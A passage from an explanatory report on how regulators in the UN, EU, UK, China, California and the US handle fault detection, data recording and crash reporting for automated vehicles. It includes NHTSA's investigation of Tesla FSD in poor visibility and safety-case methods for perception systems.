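In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the draft's definition of "other road user". Other experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal further in July. If the definition stays the same, a car that fails to detect a deer could still breach the driving requirements, but any duty that applies only to road users would not cover the deer.

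### What the car must record

A vehicle under Regulation 185 must carry a data storage system for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a correction that requires camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a matching change to the global regulation.

In the Tempe crash described earlier, the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so images from that interval would have covered the whole sequence of wrong classifications. In the San Francisco crash, the Cruise car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it hit the woman. If the impact had been the only trigger, the recording would have captured most of the dragging but ended 1.8 seconds before the car stopped.

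Images alone do not show what each module reported at the time. A company that keeps only the required images could replay them through its detector, but it would need the same software version, and the replay would not necessarily reproduce a timing error or a fault in the car's hardware.

The proposed guidance would also make the stored data retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, so investigators would not need the manufacturer's own equipment to extract it. A new UN group on event data recorders, which was due to hold its first meeting on 30 November 2026, may add to these duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its proposed tasks include rules for recorders in automated vehicles, more sensitive triggers and data that survives a fire. More sensitive triggers could help capture collisions with pedestrians, which jolt a car much less than collisions with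 other cars.

### What the manufacturer must report

Under the UN texts, manufacturers monitor their cars in service and report certain occurrences. Collisions count as critical occurrences. The drafters also considered listing every collision as a failure to meet the driving requirements, but one proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would remove collisions from the list of failures because a collision is not in itself a breach. For example, another driver may hit a car from behind at a red light even though the car met the requirements.

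Manufacturers must also report system failures that compromise driving. Guidance proposed in August 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives examples such as a loss of redundancy or capability, a hardware failure and a degradation in computing power. A failed lidar clearly qualifies, but if a working camera detector misses a woman in glare, the miss would qualify only if it counted as a loss of capability. The manufacturer would also have to notice the miss before it could report it.

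A separate category covers breaches of the driving requirements, including "systematic or repeated deviations" under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs. The near miss in low sun would fit here if it happened often. According to a note, some examples can reveal an unreasonable risk and need only a single report. A manufacturer that discovered its detector was blind in low sun would have good reason to file one without waiting for another near miss.

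Failure to reach a safe stop must also be reported. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International argued in April 2026 that the regulation does not require a report under this heading when the car stops in an unsafe place or when conflicts occur during the manoeuvre. After the San Francisco collision, the Cruise car moved to try to reach a better stopping place. That movement would have been reportable as part of a collision, but a similar manoeuvre that narrowly missed someone might not be.

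All these reports depend on the manufacturer knowing that something happened. The European Commission has presented a possible way to find near misses, using measurements that warn of danger before anyone is hurt. Researchers tested such measurements on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 dataset. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But a car that doesn't detect a person can't measure its distance to them, so the manufacturer would need a second source to notice the failure, such as another sensor or someone reviewing the images.

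The safety management requirements come closest to a duty to identify faults. The texts link monitoring and reporting to analysis, system updates and continuous improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a Commission proposal. A manufacturer can't sensibly update a system without some idea of what went wrong, but it may still stop its analysis at "the car did not brake for a pedestrian" and retrain everything at once. Similarly, Uber changed several things before it simulated the Tempe crash again.

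### Guidance and proposed amendments

The UN working party on automated vehicles submitted a guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, to the World Forum's November session. It covers how systems should perform during failures, what evidence manufacturers can offer, how to structure a safety case and how to monitor cars after sale. The document is meant to get authorities and manufacturers to apply the two regulations in the same way. The working party also set up workshops for questions about implementation, and the first took place in October.

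Governments are already proposing amendments. A mandate in GlobalAutoRegs provides for at least two rounds, so the ideas from autumn 2026 are unlikely to become law soon.

Japan's proposal is the most directly relevant to fault identification. It concerns end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. One of Japan's concerns is that investigators will find it difficult to analyse the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed to identify the issues first and decide on possible requirements later. This is good evidence that at least one government wants to know the causes of accidents, although it has not yet proposed requiring anyone to provide them.

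The United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency suggested that authorities might approve an automated driving system separately from the car that carries it. A supplier could then undergo one independent audit rather than one for every car model. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. If the system missed a pedestrian because the carmaker had mounted the camera behind a steeply sloping windscreen, both companies and the authority would have strong reason to find out where the error began.

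The Netherlands presented a different idea, a management system for AI that would cover data, model development, validation and changes. It would avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for every model update. This would save a great deal of work, but the authority would have to rely on the company to notice when a retrained detector has become worse at finding people in low sun.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

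The EU's 2022 regulation sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals, published on EUR-Lex, the driving systems are so complex that performance requirements and tests are not enough. The manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life, and must have a safety management system. Like the UN texts, the regulation requires the driving system to detect and respond to malfunctions, both in itself and in the vehicle.

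In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Safety principles under the Act must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government set a target of fully implementing it in the second half of 2027.

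The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to understand and reduce risks, without establishing blame or liability, much as the NTSB does in the United States. They can enter premises, examine evidence and require information. A company that withholds safety information from the authorities, or gives them false information, can commit an offence. An inspector could use these powers to obtain the records needed to identify a faulty module, if the company had kept them, but the Act does not require the car itself to identify the module.

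China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules built on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions.

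If the person responsible fails to take over from a Level 3 system, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should at least stop within its own lane, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

To choose between stopping at the roadside and stopping in its own lane, a car needs some information about what has failed. If its list of vehicles in the next lane is unreliable, changing lanes could cause a crash. If only its forward camera has failed, it may still be able to reach the roadside. The Chinese rule therefore gives manufacturers a practical reason to identify faulty outputs, though less reason to identify faulty modules, even though it seems to require only the right manoeuvre.

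### California's code for causes

California requires companies with permits to report system failures and state their causes. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025), a form from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, has fields for the date, time and location of each failure, and for "all underlying causes that apply". The company chooses from nine codes:

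- software issue
- hardware issue
- actions of other road users
- weather conditions
- road surface or traffic conditions
- construction
- loss of communication
- other emergencies
- collisions

These codes come closer to identifying faults than anything in the UN guidance on faults, but the categories are very broad. An error in a camera detector, in sensor fusion or in planning would each be a "software issue". A regulator could tell from the codes that one company reports far more software problems than another, but not whether two companies have the same faulty detector.

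The codes also mix causes with circumstances. If a car stops because glare has blinded its camera, one company might report weather, another might report software, and a careful one might report both. Their statistics would then differ because of how they fill in forms.

A "system failure" triggers the duty to report. The term comes from SAE's taxonomy, where it means a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving task. A company could reasonably conclude that the near miss in low sun involved no malfunction and report nothing. California would learn more about silent perception errors if it added a code for missed or misclassified road users and made clear that such errors count as system failures even when all the equipment works.

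### The US crash-reporting order

US federal law has no approval stage for automated driving systems, so crash reports are especially important. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The order took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

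A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies to a crash after which a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if they meet certain conditions, such as damage likely to exceed $1,000. A company that fails to report can be penalized up to $27,874 per violation per day.

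NHTSA reviewed the order in 2026 and kept it unchanged. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the report as basic information that lets the agency decide which crashes to follow up. It mentions fields such as the vehicle's movement before the crash, damage, injury severity, data availability and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, but none for the cause or the module at fault. A company can explain the cause in the free-text narrative, and NHTSA can request more information later.

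The agency estimates that a report takes about two hours, including one hour of an engineer's time. That is too short for the kind of analysis that Exponent did for Cruise, and a company may not yet know within five days what went wrong. With about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated vehicles expected each year, it makes sense to collect simple reports on all of them and investigate a few.

The public sees less of this information than NHTSA does. A company may ask the agency to keep confidential the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. An outsider would most need these items to work out whether several crashes had the same cause.

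If the car in low sun hits the woman, the company must report it within five days, but it need not report missing her by half a metre, because the order defines a crash by physical impact. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect near misses, but it declined because of the burden on companies. That burden would be large if every hard brake counted. Requiring reports only when a company's own review finds that the car failed to detect a person in its path would produce far fewer and much more useful reports. However, a company could avoid reporting by not reviewing its recordings.

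NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give it a chance to reconsider. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and data recording, and will accept comments until at least July 2027. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency has dropped its AV STEP proposal. Under this voluntary programme, companies would have submitted their safety processes to independent assessment.

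| Rule | Legal status in December 2026 | Duty to detect faults | Duty to identify them | Data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted by the World Forum; due to take effect in January 2027 | Yes, in effect | No explicit duty for modules; the manufacturer analyses occurrences | Images for 7 seconds either side of a trigger, and other driving-system data |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted; needs national law | As in Regulation 185 | As in Regulation 185 | The same images |
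| EU regulation of 2022 | In force | Yes | No explicit duty for modules | Manufacturer's safety documentation and vehicle data |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with further regulations to come | Left to detailed requirements | No explicit duty; inspectors can investigate causes | Information that companies must supply |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published; applies from July 2027 | Implied by the rule on severe failures | Only as far as a safe stop requires | Left to detailed requirements |
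| California permit rules | Approved in 2026 | Implied by the duty to report failures | Cause by broad category | Time, place and cause of each failure |
| US crash-reporting order | In force until April 2028 | No | No; NHTSA can ask later | Crash reports, with some items confidential |

### How Americans responded to the UN draft

At the working party's January session, the US representative said that her country was proud of the work on the UN texts and would publish the draft for comment. NHTSA then asked the public whether the requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with existing US safety standards and how they might affect innovation. These steps do not commit the United States to adopting the requirements.

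The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft's focus on performance rather than prescriptive requirements. This approach suits agencies that deal with very different designs. It would also make a duty to identify faulty modules hard to justify, because such a duty assumes that a system has modules.

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit consumer organisation, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, sent comments to NHTSA on 23 February. Consumer Reports welcomed the agency's request for input on the draft's technical merit, and the Alliance commended NHTSA's efforts to understand the industry.

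They disagree with NHTSA more specifically about crash reports. Both raised concerns about how the order defines a crash or when a company has notice of one. The Alliance wanted five business days for urgent reports instead of five calendar days. Consumer Reports and others commented on the publication of crash data. The concerns included confidentiality and whether anyone could verify that the public reports were accurate and complete.

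NHTSA rejected these changes. It argued that requiring independent verification would delay the first reports, and that it already checks them against police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints. Those sources can reveal a crash that a company left out, but are unlikely to show that a detector missed the woman for three seconds, because only the company has that record and NHTSA has to ask for it.

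## What US defect investigators ask about unreliable perception

NHTSA's standard crash report has no field for the cause, so the agency has to ask about causes when it investigates a suspected defect. The public record of these questions is unusually detailed for its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility. The investigators mostly ask whether the system detected that its cameras were impaired, how long detection took, and whether the driver was warned in time. The answers would help identify a faulty module, but Tesla could answer most of the questions without naming one.

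### Supervised driving in glare, fog and dust

Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise all the time.

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after receiving reports under its crash-reporting order of four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*.

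NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, when it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), estimates that the evaluation covered 2.4 million vehicles. On the same day the agency opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, the more detailed stage that comes before it either seeks a recall or closes the case. The opening summary for that analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), adds newer model years, which brings the total to about 3.2 million vehicles, and lists six more recent incidents for the investigators to analyse.

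The agency limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car cannot compensate for itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights. Some bright light may not count either, because a camera can adjust its exposure. Fog, dust and strong glare do count, and ISO 21448 would call them triggering conditions.

### A defect in the monitor

Tesla began removing radar from FSD's perception in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Alongside this change, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to recognise when the cameras have become unreliable and warn the driver.

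NHTSA has narrowed its description of the alleged defect. In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency described a failure of FSD as a whole to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it described a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

The agency has therefore named a component, the monitor. The file also describes perception errors. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA writes that in each of them FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Antonante and colleagues would call this a misdetection. NHTSA does not attribute it to any module or include it in the alleged defect.

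This is a reasonable way to frame a defect in a supervised system, because every camera stops working in thick enough fog and the design can still be acceptable if the driver takes over early enough. The driver cannot see how the fog has affected the software, although Tesla could object that the fog itself is visible through the windscreen. NHTSA inferred from the crash reports that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

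In the 2024 letter, investigators asked for Tesla's assessment of the causal factors, "failure mechanism(s)" and "failure mode(s)" behind the alleged defect. A full answer could have identified an unreliable module. They did not repeat the question in their longer letter of July 2026, perhaps because Tesla had already answered it.

### How long the system takes to notice

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 numbered requests. The seventh asks Tesla to describe which visibility conditions FSD recognises and continues to drive in, which ones make it hand control to the driver, and which ones it cannot recognise at all. For the conditions that end in a handover, the agency wants four intervals:

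- from the moment the fog, dust or glare first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

Investigators also ask how the system recognises the problem, for example through confidence scores or sensor checks, and whether the car brakes or steers before it disengages.

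An invented example shows why the agency wants separate intervals. Two cars travel at 60 miles per hour towards a vehicle stopped in fog, and neither detects it. The table gives the time left before each car would reach the stopped vehicle.

| Event | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Fog comes into view | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| System recognises the fog | 3 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| System alerts the driver | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

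Both drivers get 2.5 seconds of warning. If they take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake at 7 metres per second squared, both hit the stopped vehicle at about 41 miles per hour. One more second of warning would have let them stop about 2 metres short. Car A needs a monitor that recognises fog sooner. A better fog detector would not help Car B, which recognised the fog almost immediately but took another three seconds to alert the driver. The intervals show which part of the monitor was at fault, but not why the perception system missed the stopped vehicle.

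Tesla cannot take all of these figures from the car's own logs. The first interval starts when fog comes into view, before the system has recognised it, so somebody has to review the video and mark the moment. Similarly, Tesla can list the conditions that FSD cannot recognise only if it has tested the monitor against scenes that people or other instruments have labelled.

### Error counts for the monitor, distances for the cameras

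The most technical questions concern two versions of the monitoring software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test datasets and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, the threshold that triggers an alarm, and ten randomly selected training examples of each triggering condition. A separate request asks for the logic of the software that detects and classifies degraded visibility.

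These are close to the detection and false-alarm probabilities that a factor graph requires. They also show the trade-off between false alarms and misses, which a single accuracy figure does not. Suppose a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 test clips with poor visibility and 1,000 of 100,000 clear ones. It catches 90 per cent of the poor-visibility clips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clear ones, yet more than half of its alarms are false. If engineers raise the threshold so that it flags 700 poor-visibility clips and 200 clear ones, fewer than a quarter of the alarms are false, but the misses rise from 100 to 300.

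NHTSA evidently suspects that Tesla may have faced this choice. It asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking related to poor visibility, and about any trade-offs Tesla observed. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had decided to delay emergency braking because of the same worry about false alarms. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even when a monitor correctly recognises glare, the driver may miss a warning that is easy to overlook.

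Another request is more directly about perception. Tesla must state the maximum distances at which FSD and each relevant piece of its hardware detect and classify an object, and how accurately they measure relative speed. It must give these figures for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla doesn't have them, it must provide comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to decline.

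An engineer could use such distances to work out when the monitor should raise an alarm. If the cameras detect a stopped car at only 40 metres in fog, and the system needs half a second before it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from about 45 miles per hour but not from 60. A useful monitor would have to detect fog that dense at motorway speed.

However, the distances would not show whether a weakness in fog came from the cameras or from the software's training. NHTSA asks how many foggy examples Tesla used to train the monitor, but not how many it used to train the software that detects vehicles.

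### "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla had earlier given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In July the agency asked for everything related to it, including emails, test records and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets this as directing the investigation at Tesla's decision to remove radar.

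That goes a little further than the letter. NHTSA says the document appears relevant to changes in the monitor and to what Tesla understood about the limits of camera-only perception, but does not allege that the lack of radar is a defect. The lack of radar still affects the monitor as well as perception, because without a second kind of sensor for comparison, the monitor must use the camera images themselves to assess whether they are reliable.

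The agency also asks for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change, and for Tesla's definition of "regressions", a measure it uses often in its internal documents. In software, a regression usually means that something works worse after an update. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's definition has changed over time, since that could make the counts for different versions impossible to compare.

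### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Its analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

Tesla's estimate is weak evidence that the update works. "May have affected" could mean that the driver would have been warned earlier and still crashed. Tesla did the analysis itself, and the estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six crashes. NHTSA remains concerned about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

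In April 2025 Tesla also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses data closer to the sensor's raw measurements than an ordinary processed image is. NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe the technique, list the versions that have it, and assess for each crash whether it would have improved detection and the car's response. Even if it works as Tesla says, it might not help with fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

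The count of nine is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Poor labelling is a particular problem here because a car that fails to detect fog may not record that there was any. If Tesla searched its records for crashes with a visibility warning, it would miss those in which the monitor failed.

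NHTSA seems to have noticed this. Its 2024 definition of a relevant crash mentioned poor visibility that the car had detected or a customer had alleged. The 2026 definition adds conditions "identified in post-incident assessments", so a crash also counts if someone watching the video afterwards can see fog.

For every relevant crash, the agency asks for the software version, the video, the car's planned path, and the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. Tesla must also count the alerts by type, including internal alerts that the system never showed the driver. An internal alert 5 seconds before a crash would show that the monitor had detected the problem and that the failure came afterwards. If there was no alert, the monitor probably missed the problem. These records allow a limited form of fault identification, which covers a single crash and the steps from detection to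 warning.

### What the driver believed

About half of the July requests concern the driver or what Tesla tells customers. NHTSA lists fifteen public statements and asks whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". The agency also asks how Tesla tested drivers' reactions and which activities it considers acceptable for drivers while FSD is driving.

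Knowing which module is faulty would not answer any of these questions. A driver who believes FSD can handle fog may wait for it to do so, and lose the second or two that would have prevented a crash. The same delay in the monitor is therefore more dangerous when the driver trusts FSD too much.

NHTSA began another investigation of FSD in 2025, over alleged traffic violations. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) refers to the system's ability to "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" traffic signals, signs and lane markings. A car that runs a red light may have missed the light, or may have detected it and driven on. The agency distinguishes these possibilities by the function the system has to perform, so it does not need to know how Tesla has divided up the software.

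### Answers that outsiders cannot read

Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the data on each crash, the radar document, the history of changes and the efforts to reduce false alarms. Tesla said it needed time to find and compile the material. It did not ask for more time on the intervals, the detection distances or the monitor's error counts, so either it already had those figures or it expected to say that some did not exist.

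As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public version of Tesla's answers, no recall and no decision to close the case. The answers may never become public. In August 2025, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version was available. Tesla made similar requests for data on 22 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on eight incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

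In the 2026 request, Tesla argues that publication would cause substantial competitive harm because the data reveal what its software can do, what its cars record and how it investigates incidents. This argument is plausible for alarm thresholds and training data, but much less convincing for the number of seconds between the last alert and a crash. Competitors would have little use for that number, while anyone who drives the car in fog would have a strong interest in knowing it.

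### When there is no driver to warn

Robotaxis need a different remedy because a warning is useless in a car without a driver. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall over smoke in July 2026. A driverless car has to respond to smoke without help and, as with China's rule on severe failures, the safest manoeuvre may depend on which outputs are still reliable. Identifying those outputs is therefore more useful in a robotaxi than in a car that can hand over to a person.

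Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had already recalled its software over how its cars behave around stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether that remedy had worked. Behaviour is the right place to start, because if cars still pass stopped buses after the update, the problem has not been fixed. But Waymo could not work out what to try next from the number of violations alone. A car may pass a bus because it did not detect the extended stop sign, because it lost track of the sign behind another vehicle, or because it detected everything correctly and planned the wrong manoeuvre. More training images of school buses might help the car detect the sign but would not correct a planning error.

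## How a safety case for perception uses fault identification

In a safety case, which some authorities require, a company explains why it believes its car is safe enough and what evidence it has. It does this before anything has gone wrong, whereas in a defect investigation it has to explain its system afterwards. A developer can use fault identification at several points in the safety case, and a wrong diagnosis causes different problems at each.

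### Claims, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true or false statement about a property of something, such as "The car brakes for pedestrians on unlit streets." Evidence, such as the results of 500 braking tests on an unlit track, establishes facts that bear on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and here it would have to explain why results from a track also hold in a city. Developers usually divide a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly.

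An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, such as that the test dummies reflect light as real people do. A defeater is a doubt or objection that, if correct, would undercut a claim, its evidence or the reasoning between them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, a 2024 paper on checking such cases by computer, uses the term in this sense. An example is the objection that every dummy on the track wore a pale coat. The developer can resolve this defeater by testing dark coats or by narrowing the claim. Otherwise the developer must leave it open and justify accepting the remaining doubt.

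One proposed measure of confidence counts defeaters, so "8|10" means the developer has resolved eight of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this measure does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. For example, a score of 8|10 is not reassuring if one of the two unresolved defeaters is that nobody has tested the perception system on people in dark clothing.

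### A case for pedestrians at night

An imaginary robotaxi has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and drives on dry city streets at up to 30 miles per hour. The top claim of its safety case is that it does not create unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night within its operational design domain. To make this claim testable, the developer has to set a limit, such as a maximum number of injuries per million miles, and then work out what each part of the car must do to stay below it.

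At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 13.4 metres per second. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 20 metres to stop. Suppose the developer requires perception to list every pedestrian near the car's path by the time they are 40 metres away. If the list omits someone at that distance, the car has another 20 metres, or about 1.5 seconds, before it must start to respond. If the car keeps its speed until a monitor catches the omission, a monitor that takes 2 seconds is too late to prevent a collision.

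| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not create unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night | The claims below and a hazard analysis | The analysis covers every important hazard | Nobody considered a person lying in the road |
| The car stops in time for any pedestrian on its list at 20 metres | Track tests and simulations | The road is dry | Wet leaves lengthen the stopping distance |
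| Perception lists pedestrians by 40 metres and misses at most 1 in 1,000 | Labelled recordings of night drives | The recordings resemble the streets where the car will drive | Few recordings show dark clothing |
| The monitor detects at least 90 per cent of these misses within 1.5 seconds | Tests with real and artificial faults | The monitor and the detectors fail for different reasons | Dark clothing defeats both |

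If the last two claims hold, the car fails to respond in time to about one pedestrian in 10,000. The monitor claim requires only fault detection.

### From missed frames to crashes

Linking perception errors to injuries is difficult, and developers have often left this step out. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which includes a sample claim that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images that contain them. Nothing connects the two claims, so a reader cannot tell whether 87 per cent is good enough.

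Salay and colleagues connect such claims by considering one dangerous situation at a time. For each, they multiply three probabilities:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation, errors})$$

Here "errors" means a pattern of perception errors that could make the car behave dangerously. The crash risk due to perception is the sum of the results for all identified situations, plus an allowance for unidentified ones.

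In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres per hour and detects it with lidar ten times a second. Based on physics and simulation, an interruption in braking of about half a second, or five frames, could cause a crash. The tracking software loses an object only after nine consecutive missed frames, so a crash would require the detector to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames of an approach that lasts at most 55 frames. A single missed frame is harmless, so an ordinary error rate is a poor guide to risk.

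They then tested a detector on KITTI, a public collection of daytime recordings from a German city.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a vehicle ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the chance of 14 misses in one approach | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

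Weighting this by how common each kind of scene is gives at most one dangerous pattern in about 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues express the result as a crash probability of at most 2.2 in 10 million per frame. They assume one such approach every 500 metres, so this amounts to at most one crash every 5,000 kilometres. This upper limit is cautious because it treats every dangerous pattern as a crash, and the real rate could be far lower. The limit would still be useless as evidence that a driverless car is safe, though they meant it only to demonstrate the method.

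Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of the calculated total, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller share of vehicles in them than in other scenes. Their limit is high because there were only 67 frames to test. Collecting more crowded scenes would probably lower the total sooner than improving the detector would.

The result depends on every other component working as designed and on each miss being independent of the last. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses of unusual vehicles aren't independent, because a detector that misses one once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were an odd trailer that the detector never recognizes, these trailers alone would make the probability of a dangerous pattern ten times the limit they calculated for all vehicles. A pedestrian in dark clothing poses the same problem at night, because the clothing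 doesn't change between frames.

### What a wrong diagnosis does to the case

*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) describes uses for checks on a moving car, including warning an operator, triggering a planned safety response and giving developers feedback. In the night case, fault identification could similarly help the car catch errors in time and choose a fallback, and it could supply field data for testing the case's assumptions.

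The car needs a diagnosis to catch errors in time only if the developer wants it to keep its speed after alarms it classifies as harmless. In the earlier example, only the radar module detected the man in dark, wet clothes. If the monitor identifies the radar as faulty, the car drives on and hits him. If the car passes just behind him, the log records the detection as a radar ghost that the monitor correctly dismissed. A developer who used such logs as evidence would count the monitor's most dangerous mistakes as successes. Evidence that the monitor dismisses alarms correctly must therefore come from encounters in which someone has separately established who was on the road.

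A wrong diagnosis can make the fallback itself dangerous. Suppose an oncoming car's headlights dazzle the camera. If the monitor correctly identifies the camera as unreliable, the robotaxi ignores it and pulls over using lidar and radar. If the monitor identifies the lidar instead, the car steers towards the kerb using the dazzled camera and may hit someone standing there. Stopping in the lane requires no diagnosis, so the developer has to show that pulling over is safer even after allowing for wrong diagnoses.

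For example, suppose that stopping in the lane leads to a collision once in 1,000 times, pulling over after a correct diagnosis once in 10,000, and pulling over after a wrong diagnosis once in 50. Pulling over is then safer only if the diagnosis is wrong less than about 4.5 per cent of the time. If the monitor is right nine times out of ten, pulling over is more dangerous than stopping in the lane.

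Blaming the wrong module for errors in field data causes harm more slowly. If engineers attribute camera errors to the lidar, they improve the lidar module and leave a false assumption about the camera in the safety case. They can correct this later by re-examining the recordings, but until then every car in the fleet relies on the false assumption.

### AMLAS: a method for the learned parts

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

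1. Define which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet.
2. Turn them into requirements for the learned model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Collect suitable data and check it.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model with data that had no part in its development.
6. Install the model in the system and test the whole.

At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a template for that part of the argument. The stages can repeat, since a failed test may show that the training data or even the requirement was wrong.

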